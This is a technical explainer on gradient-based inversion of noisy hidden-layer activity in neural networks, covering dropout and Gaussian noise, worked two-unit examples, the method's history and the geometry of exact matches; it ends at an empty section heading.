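# Finding the input that matches a noisy hidden activity: gradient-based inversion and what it shows about a network's representation

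## What is being estimated, and from what

Gradient-based inversion finds an input that makes part of a neural network produce a given pattern of activity. A network normally takes in an image, passes numbers from layer to layer, and outputs a label. Inversion starts with the numbers at one layer and, through many small corrections, finds an image that would produce them exactly or approximately.

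Sometimes the pattern to match contains noise. Many networks are trained with deliberate randomness in their hidden layers, so passing the same image through a hundred times produces a hundred different patterns. For each pattern, one can search for the image that would come closest to producing it with the noise switched off. This expresses a disturbance across thousands of hidden units, which is hard to interpret directly, as a change in an image, which people can inspect and measure.

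### Layers and noise

Each unit in a typical layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero: ReLU(h) = max(0, h). The activity of a layer with N units is a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space.

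Once training has fixed the weights, and if there is no noise, a layer's activity depends only on the input. The layer function, f, maps the input to that activity. For the fifth layer, f is the combined computation of the first five layers.

The best-known source of noise is dropout. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, presented it as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of large networks to learn accidents of their training examples. Each time a training example goes through the network, dropout sets a random selection of units to zero, each independently of the others, and later layers receive only what is left. After training the noise goes off. Because zeroing units lowers the average activity, a common correction scales up the survivors: if p is the probability of dropping a unit, each survivor gets multiplied by 1/(1 − p). (Readers who go to the original should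 know that Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of *keeping* a unit, so their factor is 1/p.)

Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit's activity by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance σ², rather than setting some units to zero. If σ² equals p/(1 − p), the multipliers have the same mean and variance as those of rescaled dropout. At p = 0.5, their standard deviation is 1, as large as the mean.

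When either kind of noise acts only at the chosen layer, the noisy activity is r = f(x) ∗ ξ, where x is the input, ξ is the list of random multipliers and ∗ means multiplication unit by unit. Noise in earlier layers complicates the formula, but r is still the chosen layer's activity on one particular noisy run.

### The search

Given r, the problem is to find

x̂ = argmin over x\* of |r − f(x\*)|²

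Here x\* is a candidate input, |r − f(x\*)|² is the squared distance between the activities r and f(x\*) (the sum of the squared differences at each unit), and "argmin" means the candidate for which that distance is smallest. This candidate, x̂, is the matching input. The f in this formula has no noise, so all the randomness is in r, which comes from a single noisy run and stays fixed throughout the search. A second noisy run on the same x gives a different r and, usually, a different x̂.

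Nobody can solve for the matching input of a deep network by algebra, so the search uses gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, whereas training adjusts the weights and keeps the examples fixed. *Activation maximization*, a related technique that looks for an input to which a single unit responds strongly, also optimises the input while the parameters stay frozen (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025).

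One round of the search goes like this. Run the current candidate x\* forward without noise to get f(x\*). Subtract r. Carry the difference backwards through the layers by the chain rule until it reaches the input, where it has become a gradient, that is, a list of how fast the error would rise if each input value went up a little. Then move the candidate a small step the other way:

x\* ← x\* − 2η Jᵀ(f(x\*) − r)

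η sets the step size, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activities with respect to the input, taken at the current candidate. Jᵀ is its transpose. The rounds continue until the error stops falling or is small enough. The squared distance that remains then is the residual.

### A network with two units

A very small network shows all of this in numbers. It has one input x and one layer of two units:

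f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x))

At x = 1, the noise-free activity is (1, 2). If dropout removes the second unit, and we ignore the rescaling for simplicity, the noisy activity is r = (1, 0).

No input produces (1, 0) without noise, because the second unit is exactly twice the first for any positive input, and both are zero for any other input. For a positive candidate x\*, the error is (1 − x\*)² + (2x\*)², which is smallest at x\* = 0.2. The matching input is therefore x̂ = 0.2, which produces the activity (0.2, 0.4) and leaves a residual of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. A candidate of zero or below would leave an error of 1, and the original input, x = 1, would leave an error of 4.

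The matching input is near zero, even though one of the two units still has its full, correct value, because the second unit responds twice as strongly to the input as the first, so missing its target adds a lot to the error. Keeping the first unit at 1 would put the second at 2, when its target is 0.

Gradient descent converges to the same answer, 0.2. Suppose the candidate starts at x\* = 1, with η = 0.05. The differences at the two units are 0 and 2. Multiplying them by the weights 1 and 2, adding the results and doubling the sum gives a gradient of 8, so the first step moves the candidate from 1 to 0.6. The next three steps move it to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, each halving the distance to 0.2.

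With two units there are only four things dropout can do:

| Units dropped | Noisy activity r | Matching input x̂ | Activity f(x̂) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| second | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| first | (0, 2) | 0.8 | (0.8, 1.6) | 0.8 |
| both | (0, 0) | any x ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first three rows of the table follow the rule x̂ = (r₁ + 2r₂)/5, which holds whenever r₁ + 2r₂ is positive. The rule also works for Gaussian dropout. For example, multipliers of 1.5 and 0.9 turn (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.8), and the matching input is 1.02, close to the original 1 because the two disturbances nearly cancel. The last row is different because more than one input fits perfectly.

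### The original input, the matching input and the counterpart

The original input x (here 1) is what went into the network. The matching input x̂ (0.2 when the second unit drops out) is what the search returns. The deterministic counterpart f(x̂), here (0.2, 0.4), is the noise-free activity that stands in for r. In a real network, x and x̂ would be images, and f(x̂) would be a long list of unit values.

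The literature does not separate these names as clearly. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, define x̂ in a paragraph headed "Estimate of the deterministic counterpart of a noisy neural activity". The formula in that paragraph returns an input, although the counterpart of an activity should be another activity, such as f(x̂). Elsewhere they call such inputs "virtual", which is clearer. Srivastava and colleagues had already used "deterministic counterpart" for the training method obtained by averaging out dropout's noise mathematically, which involves no search for an input.

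The search estimates the input that would bring a noise-free network's activity closest to the noisy activity r, and by that standard 0.2 is exactly right. The word "estimate" can also mislead, because it suggests an attempt to recover x from r, for which 0.2 would be a poor guess at 1. Someone who wanted x and knew that dropout had put the zero there would ignore the second unit and read x = 1 off the first. The search makes no such correction for dropout and treats the zero as a value to match, like any other.

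The distance between x̂ and x is still informative, because it measures the effect of the noise in units of the input. Dropping the second unit had about the same effect as reducing the input from 1 to 0.2, and dropping the first had about the same effect as reducing it to 0.8. These equivalences are only approximate because, in both cases, a residual of 0.8 remains that no change of input can account for.

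### From network inversion to noisy targets

The search is about as old as the popular use of backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that carries errors backwards through a network. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that a network relates an input, a set of weights and an output, and that one can solve for any of the three given the other two. Running the network forward gives the output, and learning gives the weights. Solving for the input needs almost the same derivation as learning, with the squared error carried back to the input units.

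Williams tested inversion on a toy version of NETtalk, a network that converted spelling into speech sounds. His network took three letters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one, and he trained it on seven short words such as "can", "car" and "con". He then fixed the weights and inverted the network to get spellings from sounds. He started all the unknown letter units at the same small value, typically 0.1, and about 50 rounds of adjustment produced a good match to a target sound. When he supplied the sounds of a word one after another, the vowel was at first ambiguous (the middle sound of "con" is also that of "car"), but in every such trial the correct letter clearly stood out once he supplied the next sound. Williams said that the network was tiny and the problems easy. He also noted that inversion is in general underdetermined, meaning that the target alone does not determine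 which input to return.

Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for continuous multilayer networks in general, again minimising a squared error at the output. They reported that the result depends on where the search starts, and recommended inversion as a tool for examining what networks had learned. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, describe this work as an independent rediscovery. In a short history posted to a Usenet group, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden (1992) named Williams's 1986 paper as the earliest he had found. The post also lists uses of the method at the time, including choosing actions for a controller and generating counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes.

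By the mid-1990s, simulation software included inversion as a built-in function. The manual page *The Algorithm* (1995), from the University of Stuttgart, describes a search that starts from a uniform input pattern and stops once the output is within a preset distance of the target. As in the work of Williams and of Linden and Kindermann, the target is an *output* pattern.

Hidden activities became prominent targets for inversion with the deep image classifiers of the 2010s. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) took the noiseless activity that a photograph evokes at some layer and searched for images that evoke the same activity. They minimized the squared error plus a penalty that favors natural-looking images. An exact match exists here because the photograph itself is one.

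That guarantee disappears when the target is noisy. Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout as Data Augmentation*, ran an input through a network with dropout, kept the resulting activity as the target, and minimised the squared error over inputs to the same network without dropout. They explicitly assumed that some input comes close to the noisy activity, and the two-unit network shows why they needed this assumption. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal later adopted the procedure, credited it to them, and wrote it for Gaussian noise in the form given above.

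Forty years after Williams, *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) makes the same point about underdetermination in modern feature inversion. Matching a target generally narrows the answer to a class of inputs, and the starting point, any added preferences and the search path determine which of those inputs is found.

### What the estimates are for

Bouthillier and colleagues wanted to know what dropout does during training. If each noisy run resembles a noise-free run on a slightly different input, dropout in effect adds training examples, and one can test this by training on the matching inputs directly. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal collected the matching inputs for many noisy runs on one stimulus and measured their spread, as a sign of how finely the layer distinguishes stimuli similar to that one.

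A more recent use of inversion judges success by comparing the result with the original input. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) add Gaussian noise to the hidden activities of vision and language models, invert the noisy activities, and record how far the noise can move an activity before the search no longer returns something close to the original image or text. Here x̂ is an estimate of x, so a small residual does not count as success if the search returns the wrong input.

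## Choosing the layer, the noise and the measure of error

Before starting a search, researchers have to choose the layer, the noise and how to measure the distance between a candidate's activity and the noisy activity. Each choice can change the matching input, sometimes by a lot, and they can easily mistake the effect of a choice for a fact about the network.

### Keeping the average activity right

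Dropout draws a number mᵢ for each unit i, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. With the usual rescaling, the noisy activity is

rᵢ = fᵢ(x) · mᵢ / (1 − p)

With Gaussian dropout, the normal multiplier ξᵢ, whose variance is σ², takes the place of mᵢ / (1 − p).

Dividing by 1 − p compensates for mᵢ having a mean of 1 − p. Without the division, the noisy runs would average (1 − p)f(x), while the noise-free network produces f(x). *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* (2018) gives the general rule that, because the noise acts only during training, the multipliers should have mean 1 so that each unit's average stays at its noise-free value.

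The two-unit network, f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x)), illustrates how breaking this rule affects an inversion. With x = 1 and p = 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely.

| Units dropped | x̂ without rescaling | x̂ with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 |
| second | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| first | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| both | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |

(Where both units drop out, the table uses 0, which gradient descent approaches from a positive starting point.)

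Without rescaling, the matching inputs average half the original because a factor of two is missing, and a reader might mistake this for dropout weakening the input. Rescaling brings the mean back to 1, though it makes some individual rows look odd. For example, if no unit drops out, the matching input is 2, because rescaling has doubled both activities and there are no zeros to offset the doubling.

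Some networks use the older convention of Srivastava and colleagues, which leaves the surviving units unscaled during training and multiplies the weights by the probability of keeping a unit afterwards. The mask then needs no rescaling, but the noise-free activity does, so the search should compare m ∗ f(x) with (1 − p)f(x\*). In the two-unit network this gives the same answers as the right-hand column.

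With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the matching input can take a continuous range of values instead of only four. About one multiplier in six is negative, which gives its unit a negative activity that no ReLU unit can produce. In about 11% of runs, the noise makes the best match zero or below. If we count those runs as zero, the mean matching input is about 1.05. So x̂ can have the wrong average even when r has the right one, because x̂ is generally not a linear function of r.

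The two kinds of noise work almost equally well for training. Srivastava and colleagues measured 1.08% error with ordinary dropout and 0.95% with Gaussian dropout on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 12.6% and 12.5% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal inverted activities under both, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in a problem with one-dimensional inputs and dropout at a rate of 0.2 in a problem with two-dimensional inputs. The dropout multipliers have a standard deviation of only √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5, so the resulting disturbances are not directly comparable in size.

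Neither kind of noise affects a unit that is already at zero, and many layers have a large share of such units. *Neural Network Regularization via Robust Weight Factorization* (2014) reports that 50% of units in ReLU networks are silent, and up to 75% after training with dropout. Dropout at p = 0.5 would then newly silence only an eighth to a quarter of the layer. Additive noise, which Onoo and colleagues use, also disturbs the silent units.

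Where the noise enters also matters. Suppose the two-unit network has a further unit above it that computes ReLU(2h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the first two. Without noise, this unit outputs 0 for every input, because h₂ is always twice h₁. With rescaled dropout on the layer below and x = 1, it outputs 4 when only the second unit drops out and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. Rescaling corrects the average of the layer on which the noise acts, but a nonlinear layer further up can still have the wrong average. An experiment is therefore easiest to interpret when it puts noise only on the layer whose activity it inverts.

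Noise can also be applied to the weights, as in DropConnect, a relative of dropout that removes single connections instead of whole units. *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* points out that this amounts to noise on the activities with a separate mask for each unit in the layer above. Each of those units receives its own noisy version of the layer below, so the layer below has no single r to match, and the search has to take its target from the layer above.

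### What squared error assumes

Squared error has a statistical justification, which holds for one particular kind of noise. Suppose that r is the noise-free activity of some input x\* plus independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation s at each of the N units. The probability density of seeing r is then

P(r | x\*) = ∏ᵢ (1 / (s√(2π))) · exp(−(rᵢ − fᵢ(x\*))² / 2s²)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

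−log P(r | x\*) = |r − f(x\*)|² / 2s² + N log(s√(2π))

Only the first term depends on the candidate, so the input with the smallest squared error is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the input that makes the observed activity most probable. Onoo and colleagues add this kind of noise, and for images they minimise the squared error. For text they minimise the squared error minus the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two activities point in the same direction). This loss does not follow from the derivation.

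Gaussian dropout breaks the assumption of equal noise, because the standard deviation at unit i is σfᵢ(x). A unit with activity 10 typically strays ten times as far as a unit with activity 1, and contributes a hundred times as much to the squared error. The most active units therefore largely decide where the search ends, although in relative terms they are no more reliable than the others. For units with positive noise-free activity, the negative log-likelihood is now

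−log P(r | x\*) = Σᵢ [(rᵢ − fᵢ(x\*))² / (2σ²fᵢ(x\*)²) + log fᵢ(x\*)] + constant

The first term measures each error relative to the candidate's own activity. The logarithm penalises larger activities because the noise around them is more spread out, which makes any single value less probable.

A simpler compromise is weighted squared error, which divides each squared difference by a fixed number. For multiplicative noise, the natural divisor is fᵢ(x)², which the experimenter can compute because they have the original input. Dividing by rᵢ² instead would fail under dropout, because a dropped unit would get infinite weight.

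The choice makes a visible difference even with two units. For the earlier noisy activity r = (1.5, 1.8), plain squared error returned 1.02. The first unit's activity alone corresponds to an input of 1.5 and the second's to 0.9, and squared error gives the second reading four times the weight of the first. Weighted squared error gives them equal weight and returns 1.2. The full likelihood with σ = 1 returns about 0.77, because the logarithm shifts the estimate towards smaller inputs.

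In this example, squared error happens to give the answer closest to the original. Over many draws, its answers vary more than those of the equal weighting, with a standard deviation of about 0.69 against 0.61, excluding runs that end at zero. This is a good reason to prefer weighting if the aim is to recover x, but a weaker one if the aim is to find the noise-free activity nearest to r, because squared error then defines "nearest" without assuming anything about where the noise came from.

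Cosine distance ignores the overall size of the activity. It is

1 − (r · f(x\*)) / (|r| |f(x\*)|)

and does not change when either activity doubles. Correlation distance does the same after subtracting from each activity its average over the units, so it also ignores a constant added to every unit.

In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) used cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the vectors it compares. They first recovered embeddings (the lists of numbers that a large pretrained model computes from images) from the weights of a classifier, then inverted the pretrained model to get pictures. The recovered embeddings could have a very different scale from the true ones, and squared error was highly sensitive to even small changes of scale. Cosine similarity avoided this problem and gave pictures of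 similar quality.

An experimenter who adds dropout knows the scale of r, so cosine distance discards useful information. In the two-unit network, every positive input produces an activity in the direction (1, 2), so the cosine distance to r = (1, 0) is 0.55 for all of them and there is nothing to minimise. Deeper networks with a bias at each unit are usually less extreme, but cosine distance still cannot separate two inputs whose activities differ only in strength. It also stays the same if the experimenter forgets a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is convenient but makes the mistake harder to find.

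The search can use one measure of error and the report of the results another. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal minimise squared error when they invert an activity, but use cosine distance to compare the distance between two stimuli across layers with different numbers of units. They suggest also trying measures that are sensitive to absolute amplitude. Onoo and colleagues likewise report the size of a disturbance as a correlation distance, because it has no units and does not depend on the number of dimensions.

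Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, divide the squared error by |r|², which keeps the amplitude and still gives a comparable scale (in their case the target is noise-free). Since r is fixed during the search, the division doesn't change the best match, but it does express each residual relative to the size of its target. Without rescaling, the noisy activities (1, 0) and (0, 2) of the two-unit network both leave a residual of 0.8, which is 80% of the first target's squared size but only 20% of the second's. The division also matters when the search includes a penalty for unnatural images, because the balance between error and penalty would otherwise need careful tuning for each kind of representation.

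### A zero as a value to reproduce

Dropout also has a likelihood, but maximizing it is not the same as minimizing squared error. Under rescaled dropout, a unit with positive noisy activity rᵢ must have survived, and its noise-free activity is exactly (1 − p)rᵢ. A zero is much less informative, because the unit may have been silent already or dropout may have silenced it. The most probable input therefore reproduces the surviving units' noise-free activities exactly, and dropout accounts for any zeros it does not reproduce.

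In the two-unit network, fitting only the units that have not dropped out recovers x = 1 exactly if one unit remains. Minimizing the squared error over both units instead gives 0.4 or 1.6, depending on which one drops out. If both drop out, there are no units left to fit.

Mahendran and Vedaldi use a form of squared error that would do this in a real network. They multiply the differences by a mask of zeros and ones, so that only chosen units count. They introduced the mask to study parts of a representation, but an experimenter could use the dropout mask instead, after undoing the rescaling. It is better to save the mask from the noisy run than to guess it from the zeros in r, because a unit that dropout kept may also have an activity of zero. Such a unit still constrains the input, since an input that activates it cannot be the original.

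This masked error is always zero at the original x, so a search that starts there never moves. A search that starts elsewhere may or may not reach x, depending on how tightly the surviving units constrain the input. For example, if 15% of a layer's 1,000 units are active and half of those survive, about 75 exact values remain. These cannot determine the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit on their own, although the surviving inactive units narrow the choice somewhat. Many images would then fit as well as x does, and the result would depend on a prior or the starting point.

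The original input gives zero masked error, so minimizing that error may only recover an input that is already known, which would reveal nothing about the noise. The full squared error also counts the dropped units, treating their zeros as values to reproduce. In the list of numbers that the layer above the dropout receives, a dropped unit and a silent unit look the same. The search therefore has to match the zeros to find an input that would make a noise-free network pass on a similar list.

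Bouthillier and colleagues looked at what this does to images. They trained autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer, with dropout on that layer. For a given MNIST digit, they forced each of the five most active hidden units to zero in turn and searched for the matching image. In the matching images, the stroke that the unit detects is broken up in a way that silences the unit but keeps other units that respond to the same region at about the same level. Erasing the stroke would also lower the activity of those other units, which the full squared error penalises. If the error had counted only the units that weren't zeroed, a search starting from the digit would have returned it unchanged.

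*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* makes a related distinction between finding inputs that are compatible with an activity and studying the input that actually produced it. An ordinary search finds compatible inputs by matching a target, and it takes derivatives at each successive candidate, which may lie far from the source input. To study the source input, the paper's method also uses the network's state while processing that input, and takes derivatives there. The two procedures answer different questions, so neither is a better version of the other, and a study's images are hard to interpret if the question is not stated.

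### One layer or several

Inverting one layer at a time is the natural choice for studying a representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi contrast this with style transfer, which generates images that match activities and statistics from several layers at once. Matching the shallow layers adds realistic texture, so the images look better, but they are less informative about the deep layer because a detail may come from the shallow targets rather than from what the deep layer retains.

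Dropout training is a different case, because the noise usually acts on several layers in the same run. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore wrote down a loss that covers all n hidden layers:

L = Σᵢ λᵢ |f⁽ⁱ⁾(x\*⁽ⁱ⁾) − r⁽ⁱ⁾|²

Here f⁽ⁱ⁾ is the layer function of layer i, r⁽ⁱ⁾ is its noisy activity, and λᵢ is the layer's weight in the sum. Each layer has its own candidate x\*⁽ⁱ⁾, so the sum amounts to n separate searches. It is harder to find one input that matches the activity at every layer.

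They argue in their appendix that an exact answer to this problem almost never exists. Suppose that some x\* reproduces the noisy activity of layer i − 1 exactly. Layer i then receives the same input in the noise-free run on x\* as it did in the noisy run on x, so it computes the same activities a. But in the noisy run, dropout multiplied those activities by a mask m. For x\* to match layer i as well, a must equal m ∗ a, which requires dropout to have kept every active unit. Inactive units don't matter, because their activity is zero with or without the mask.

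If a layer has d units, a fraction s of them are active, and dropout keeps each unit with probability p, then the probability that all the active units survive is p^(ds). The proof uses p for the probability of keeping a unit, not dropping it. For p = 0.5, d = 1,000 and s = 0.15, the result is 0.5¹⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The paper gives 10⁻⁴⁷, but this error does not affect the argument.

This probability applies to the mask without rescaling, which the proof uses. With rescaling, an active unit's multiplier is either 0 or 1/(1 − p), never 1, so an exact match at both layers is impossible if layer i has any active units. With Gaussian multipliers, the probability is also zero.

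The proof does not rule out a close match. Suppose dropout removes only one unit, in the second layer, whose activity was 0.1. The original input then misses the target by a squared error of 0.01. Under the proof, this counts as a failure, just as it would if dropout had removed half the layer. In the main text, Bouthillier and colleagues use the proof to say that a single input is unlikely to reduce the loss significantly, but the proof does not establish this.

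With a bare mask and p = 0.5, an input that matched the first layer perfectly would on average have a squared error in the second layer equal to half of that layer's total squared activity. A single input has to trade accuracy in one layer against accuracy in the other, and only experiment can show how good the best compromise is.

Bouthillier and colleagues ran that experiment on networks with two hidden layers of 750 to 2,500 units, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Twenty gradient steps were enough to find single inputs that they judged to be good approximations for the whole network. Training on one such input per example, instead of one per layer, saved them a lot of time. They judged the approximation good enough mainly because of the accuracy of the networks trained this way, not the size of the residuals. They called for tests on larger networks.

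## Whether any input reproduces the noisy activity

The search always returns an input, even when no input produces the noisy activity r exactly. An exact match exists only if r is in the reachable set, the set of all activities that inputs can produce without noise.

In the two-unit network f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x)), the reachable set is the ray from (0, 0) through (1, 2). The noisy activity r = (1, 0) lies off this ray. The nearest point on the ray is (0.2, 0.4), and the residual of 0.8 is the squared distance from r to that point.

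The ray has one dimension because the network has one input, and it lies in a plane because the layer has two units. In general, K inputs trace out a surface of at most K dimensions in the N-dimensional space of activities. If N is larger than K, this surface has no volume, so Gaussian noise added to every unit will move the activity off it with probability 1.

### How much of the noise ends up in the input

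The noise vector is n = r − f(x), the difference between the noisy and the noise-free activity. In the example it is (0, −2), which is the sum of (−0.8, −1.6), parallel to the ray, and (0.8, −0.4), perpendicular to it. The parallel part moves the activity from (1, 2) to (0.2, 0.4), which changes the matching input from 1 to 0.2. The perpendicular part has a squared length of 0.8 and remains as the residual.

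The same split works in larger networks if the noise is small. Close to f(x) the reachable set is nearly flat, and a small change δ in the input changes the activity by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. The search finds the δ for which Jδ is closest to n, which gives

x̂ − x ≈ (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀn

residual ≈ |n − Pn|², with P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

Here Pn is the part of the noise that lies along the reachable set. The formulas require the K columns of J to be linearly independent, which means every small change to the input changes the activity.

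Suppose the noise is independent across units, with mean zero and variance σ² at each unit. It then has variance σ² along any direction in the space of activities. K mutually perpendicular directions lie along the reachable set and the other N − K are perpendicular to it, so the expected residual is about (N − K)σ².

Curve fitting uses the same count. *Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting* (2012) explains it with a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters. A line can pass through any two points, so two points leave no error, and N points leave the equivalent of N − 2 independent errors. In an inversion, the units are the data points and the input values are the parameters.

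For a layer of 2,500 units and an input of 784 pixels, the formula gives 1,716σ² out of a total noise energy (expected squared length) of 2,500σ². About 69% of that energy would stay in the residual, and the other 31% would affect the matching input.

Image denoising methods use this. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that generate an image of n pixels from a code of k numbers. They searched for the code whose image came closest to a noisy photograph, which is the same problem as inverting a layer with K = k and N = n. For random weights, layers that widen quickly enough and small noise, they proved that a gradient method leaves only about k/n of the noise energy in the generated image, up to factors that depend on the network's depth and layer sizes. They found the same rate in experiments with trained generators.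 The residual, which they wanted to remove as noise, corresponds in a study of dropout to the part of the disturbance that the matching input does not reproduce.

### When the formula fails

The formula (N − K)σ² assumes that every unit has equal noise, but dropout adds more noise to more active units. With rescaled dropout at p = 0.5, the two-unit network at x = 1 has noise variances of 1 and 4, because the second unit is twice as active. If σ² is set to their average, 2.5, the formula predicts a residual of 2.5. The actual residuals for the four masks are 0, 3.2, 3.2 and 0, with a mean of 1.6. The true mean is lower because the noisier unit also responds more strongly to the input, so more of its noise points along the ray.

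Silent units also change the count, because a ReLU unit well below its threshold does not respond to small changes in the input, so its row of J is zero. If 375 of the 2,500 units are active, J has rank at most 375, and that rank should replace K in the formula. Weak additive noise then leaves about 2,125σ², or 85% of the noise, because the input cannot correct any of the noise at the silent units. Weak multiplicative noise leaves nothing, because it does not affect the silent units, and 784 inputs are generally enough to adjust the 375 active ones.

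Strong noise causes a further problem because the reachable set bends. *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* (2010) warns that for nonlinear models the effective number of independent errors can be anywhere from zero to N − 1, and calls N minus the number of parameters "a completely unjustified guess". For example, as a single input variable changes, the activity might trace a long curve that folds back and forth until it nearly fills the plane. Every noisy activity would then be close to some point on the curve, so the effective number would be near zero even though N − K is 1. The nearest point might also lie on a different fold, produced by an input far from the original. The formula is safe only while the noise is small compared with the distance over which the reachable set bends or folds.

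### Layers with no more units than inputs

An exact match is easy to guarantee for a single layer with at least as many inputs as units. Such a layer computes f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is its N × K matrix of weights and b its list of constants. If the N rows of W are linearly independent, which requires K ≥ N, then the equation Wx\* + b = r has a solution for every r. One solution is

x\* = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(r − b)

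Dropout never makes an activity negative, so the ReLU leaves r unchanged and the match is exact. Random weights from any continuous distribution have linearly independent rows with probability 1. For the layers above, dropout in such a layer is therefore equivalent to changing the input. If K exceeds N, many inputs fit equally well.

Having enough inputs does not guarantee an exact match if the rows of the weight matrix are dependent. For example, a layer with two inputs and the activities ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) can reach only a ray of activities, because both units depend only on the sum of the inputs. Random weights almost never produce exactly dependent rows, but they can come close. Changing the second unit to ReLU(2x₁ + 2.02x₂) makes the rows independent, so an exact match for r = (1, 0) now exists. If the original input was (1, 0), however, the nearest exact match is (101,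 −100), which is too far away to count as a slightly altered version of the original.

The guarantee does not extend to several ReLU layers, even if each is no wider than the one below. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose first layer computes a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂), and whose second layer computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂) and ReLU(a₁ + 2a₂). The input (1, 0) gives the second-layer activity (1, 1), and dropping the second unit without rescaling gives r = (1, 0). Solving a₁ + a₂ = 1 and a₁ + 2a₂ = 0 gives a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1, but the first layer cannot output −1. The reachable set is the wedge between the directions (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the best match is (0.5, 0.5), with a residual of 0.5.

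An activation function that can output any value removes this obstacle. LeakyReLU, for instance, multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. With 0.1, the first layer outputs −1 when x₂ = −10, so the input (2, −10) reproduces r exactly. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that LeakyReLU is one-to-one, so it can be undone at every layer. If every weight matrix has linearly independent rows, one can work backwards from any r to an input.

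### Counting equalities and inequalities

The networks of Bouthillier and colleagues did not meet the condition for a guaranteed match. Their inputs had 784 values for MNIST and 781 for CIFAR-10 after compression, while the first hidden layer had 1,500 or 2,500 units. One design had a second layer of only 750 units, but it followed a ReLU layer of 1,500.

This does not mean that exact matches were impossible, because a zero is easier to match than a positive value. If rᵢ is positive, the input must satisfy an equality:

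wᵢ · x\* + bᵢ = rᵢ

If rᵢ is zero, an inequality is enough:

wᵢ · x\* + bᵢ ≤ 0

Here wᵢ is the row of weights for unit i. Each equality confines the input to a hyperplane, and each inequality confines it to one side of a hyperplane. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) describes the preimage of an activity as the intersection of these sets, which may be empty, a single point or a region.

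Each equality reduces the dimension of the set of possible inputs by one, which an inequality generally does not do. The number of equalities depends on the noise and on how many units are active. The table gives the counts for a first layer of 2,500 units, using the shares of active units mentioned earlier. Weak Gaussian dropout here means noise that leaves all active units positive.

| Share of units active | Equalities, weak Gaussian dropout | Equalities, dropout at p = 0.5 | Inequalities, dropout at p = 0.5 |
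|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 375 | about 188 | about 2,312 |
| 25% | 625 | about 313 | about 2,187 |
| 50% | 1,250 | about 625 | about 1,875 |

When half the units are active, Gaussian dropout imposes 1,250 equalities on 784 input pixels, so almost surely no input matches the noisy activity exactly. Ordinary dropout imposes only about 625 equalities, which 784 pixels can generally satisfy, even though the layer has more than three times as many units as the input has pixels.

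The inequalities can still rule out a match. In the two-unit network, r = (1, 0) imposes one equality on one input, and its only solution, x\* = 1, violates the inequality 2x\* ≤ 0. In the large layer with 15% of its units active, solving a linear system gives a change to the image that brings all 375 originally active units to their targets. That change also shifts the weighted sums of the 2,125 silent units, and if it pushes any of them above zero, the match is no longer exact. Whether the 409 spare dimensions are enough to avoid this depends on the weights and the image.

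For a single layer, Lei and colleagues note that the equalities and inequalities form a linear program, so standard software can efficiently find an exact match or show that there is none. The problem is much harder for deeper networks. Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether an exact input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four layers, even with only two outputs. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. So a positive residual after a long search through a deep network does not prove that r is unreachable.

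Strong Gaussian dropout is simpler, because a single negative multiplier on an active unit rules out an exact match. With a standard deviation of 1 and 375 active units, the chance that every multiplier is positive is about 10⁻²⁸. The closest output a unit can produce to a negative target is zero, so on average the negative targets alone leave a residual of at least 7.5% of the layer's total squared activity, however many inputs there are.

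### Building blocks that can produce every output

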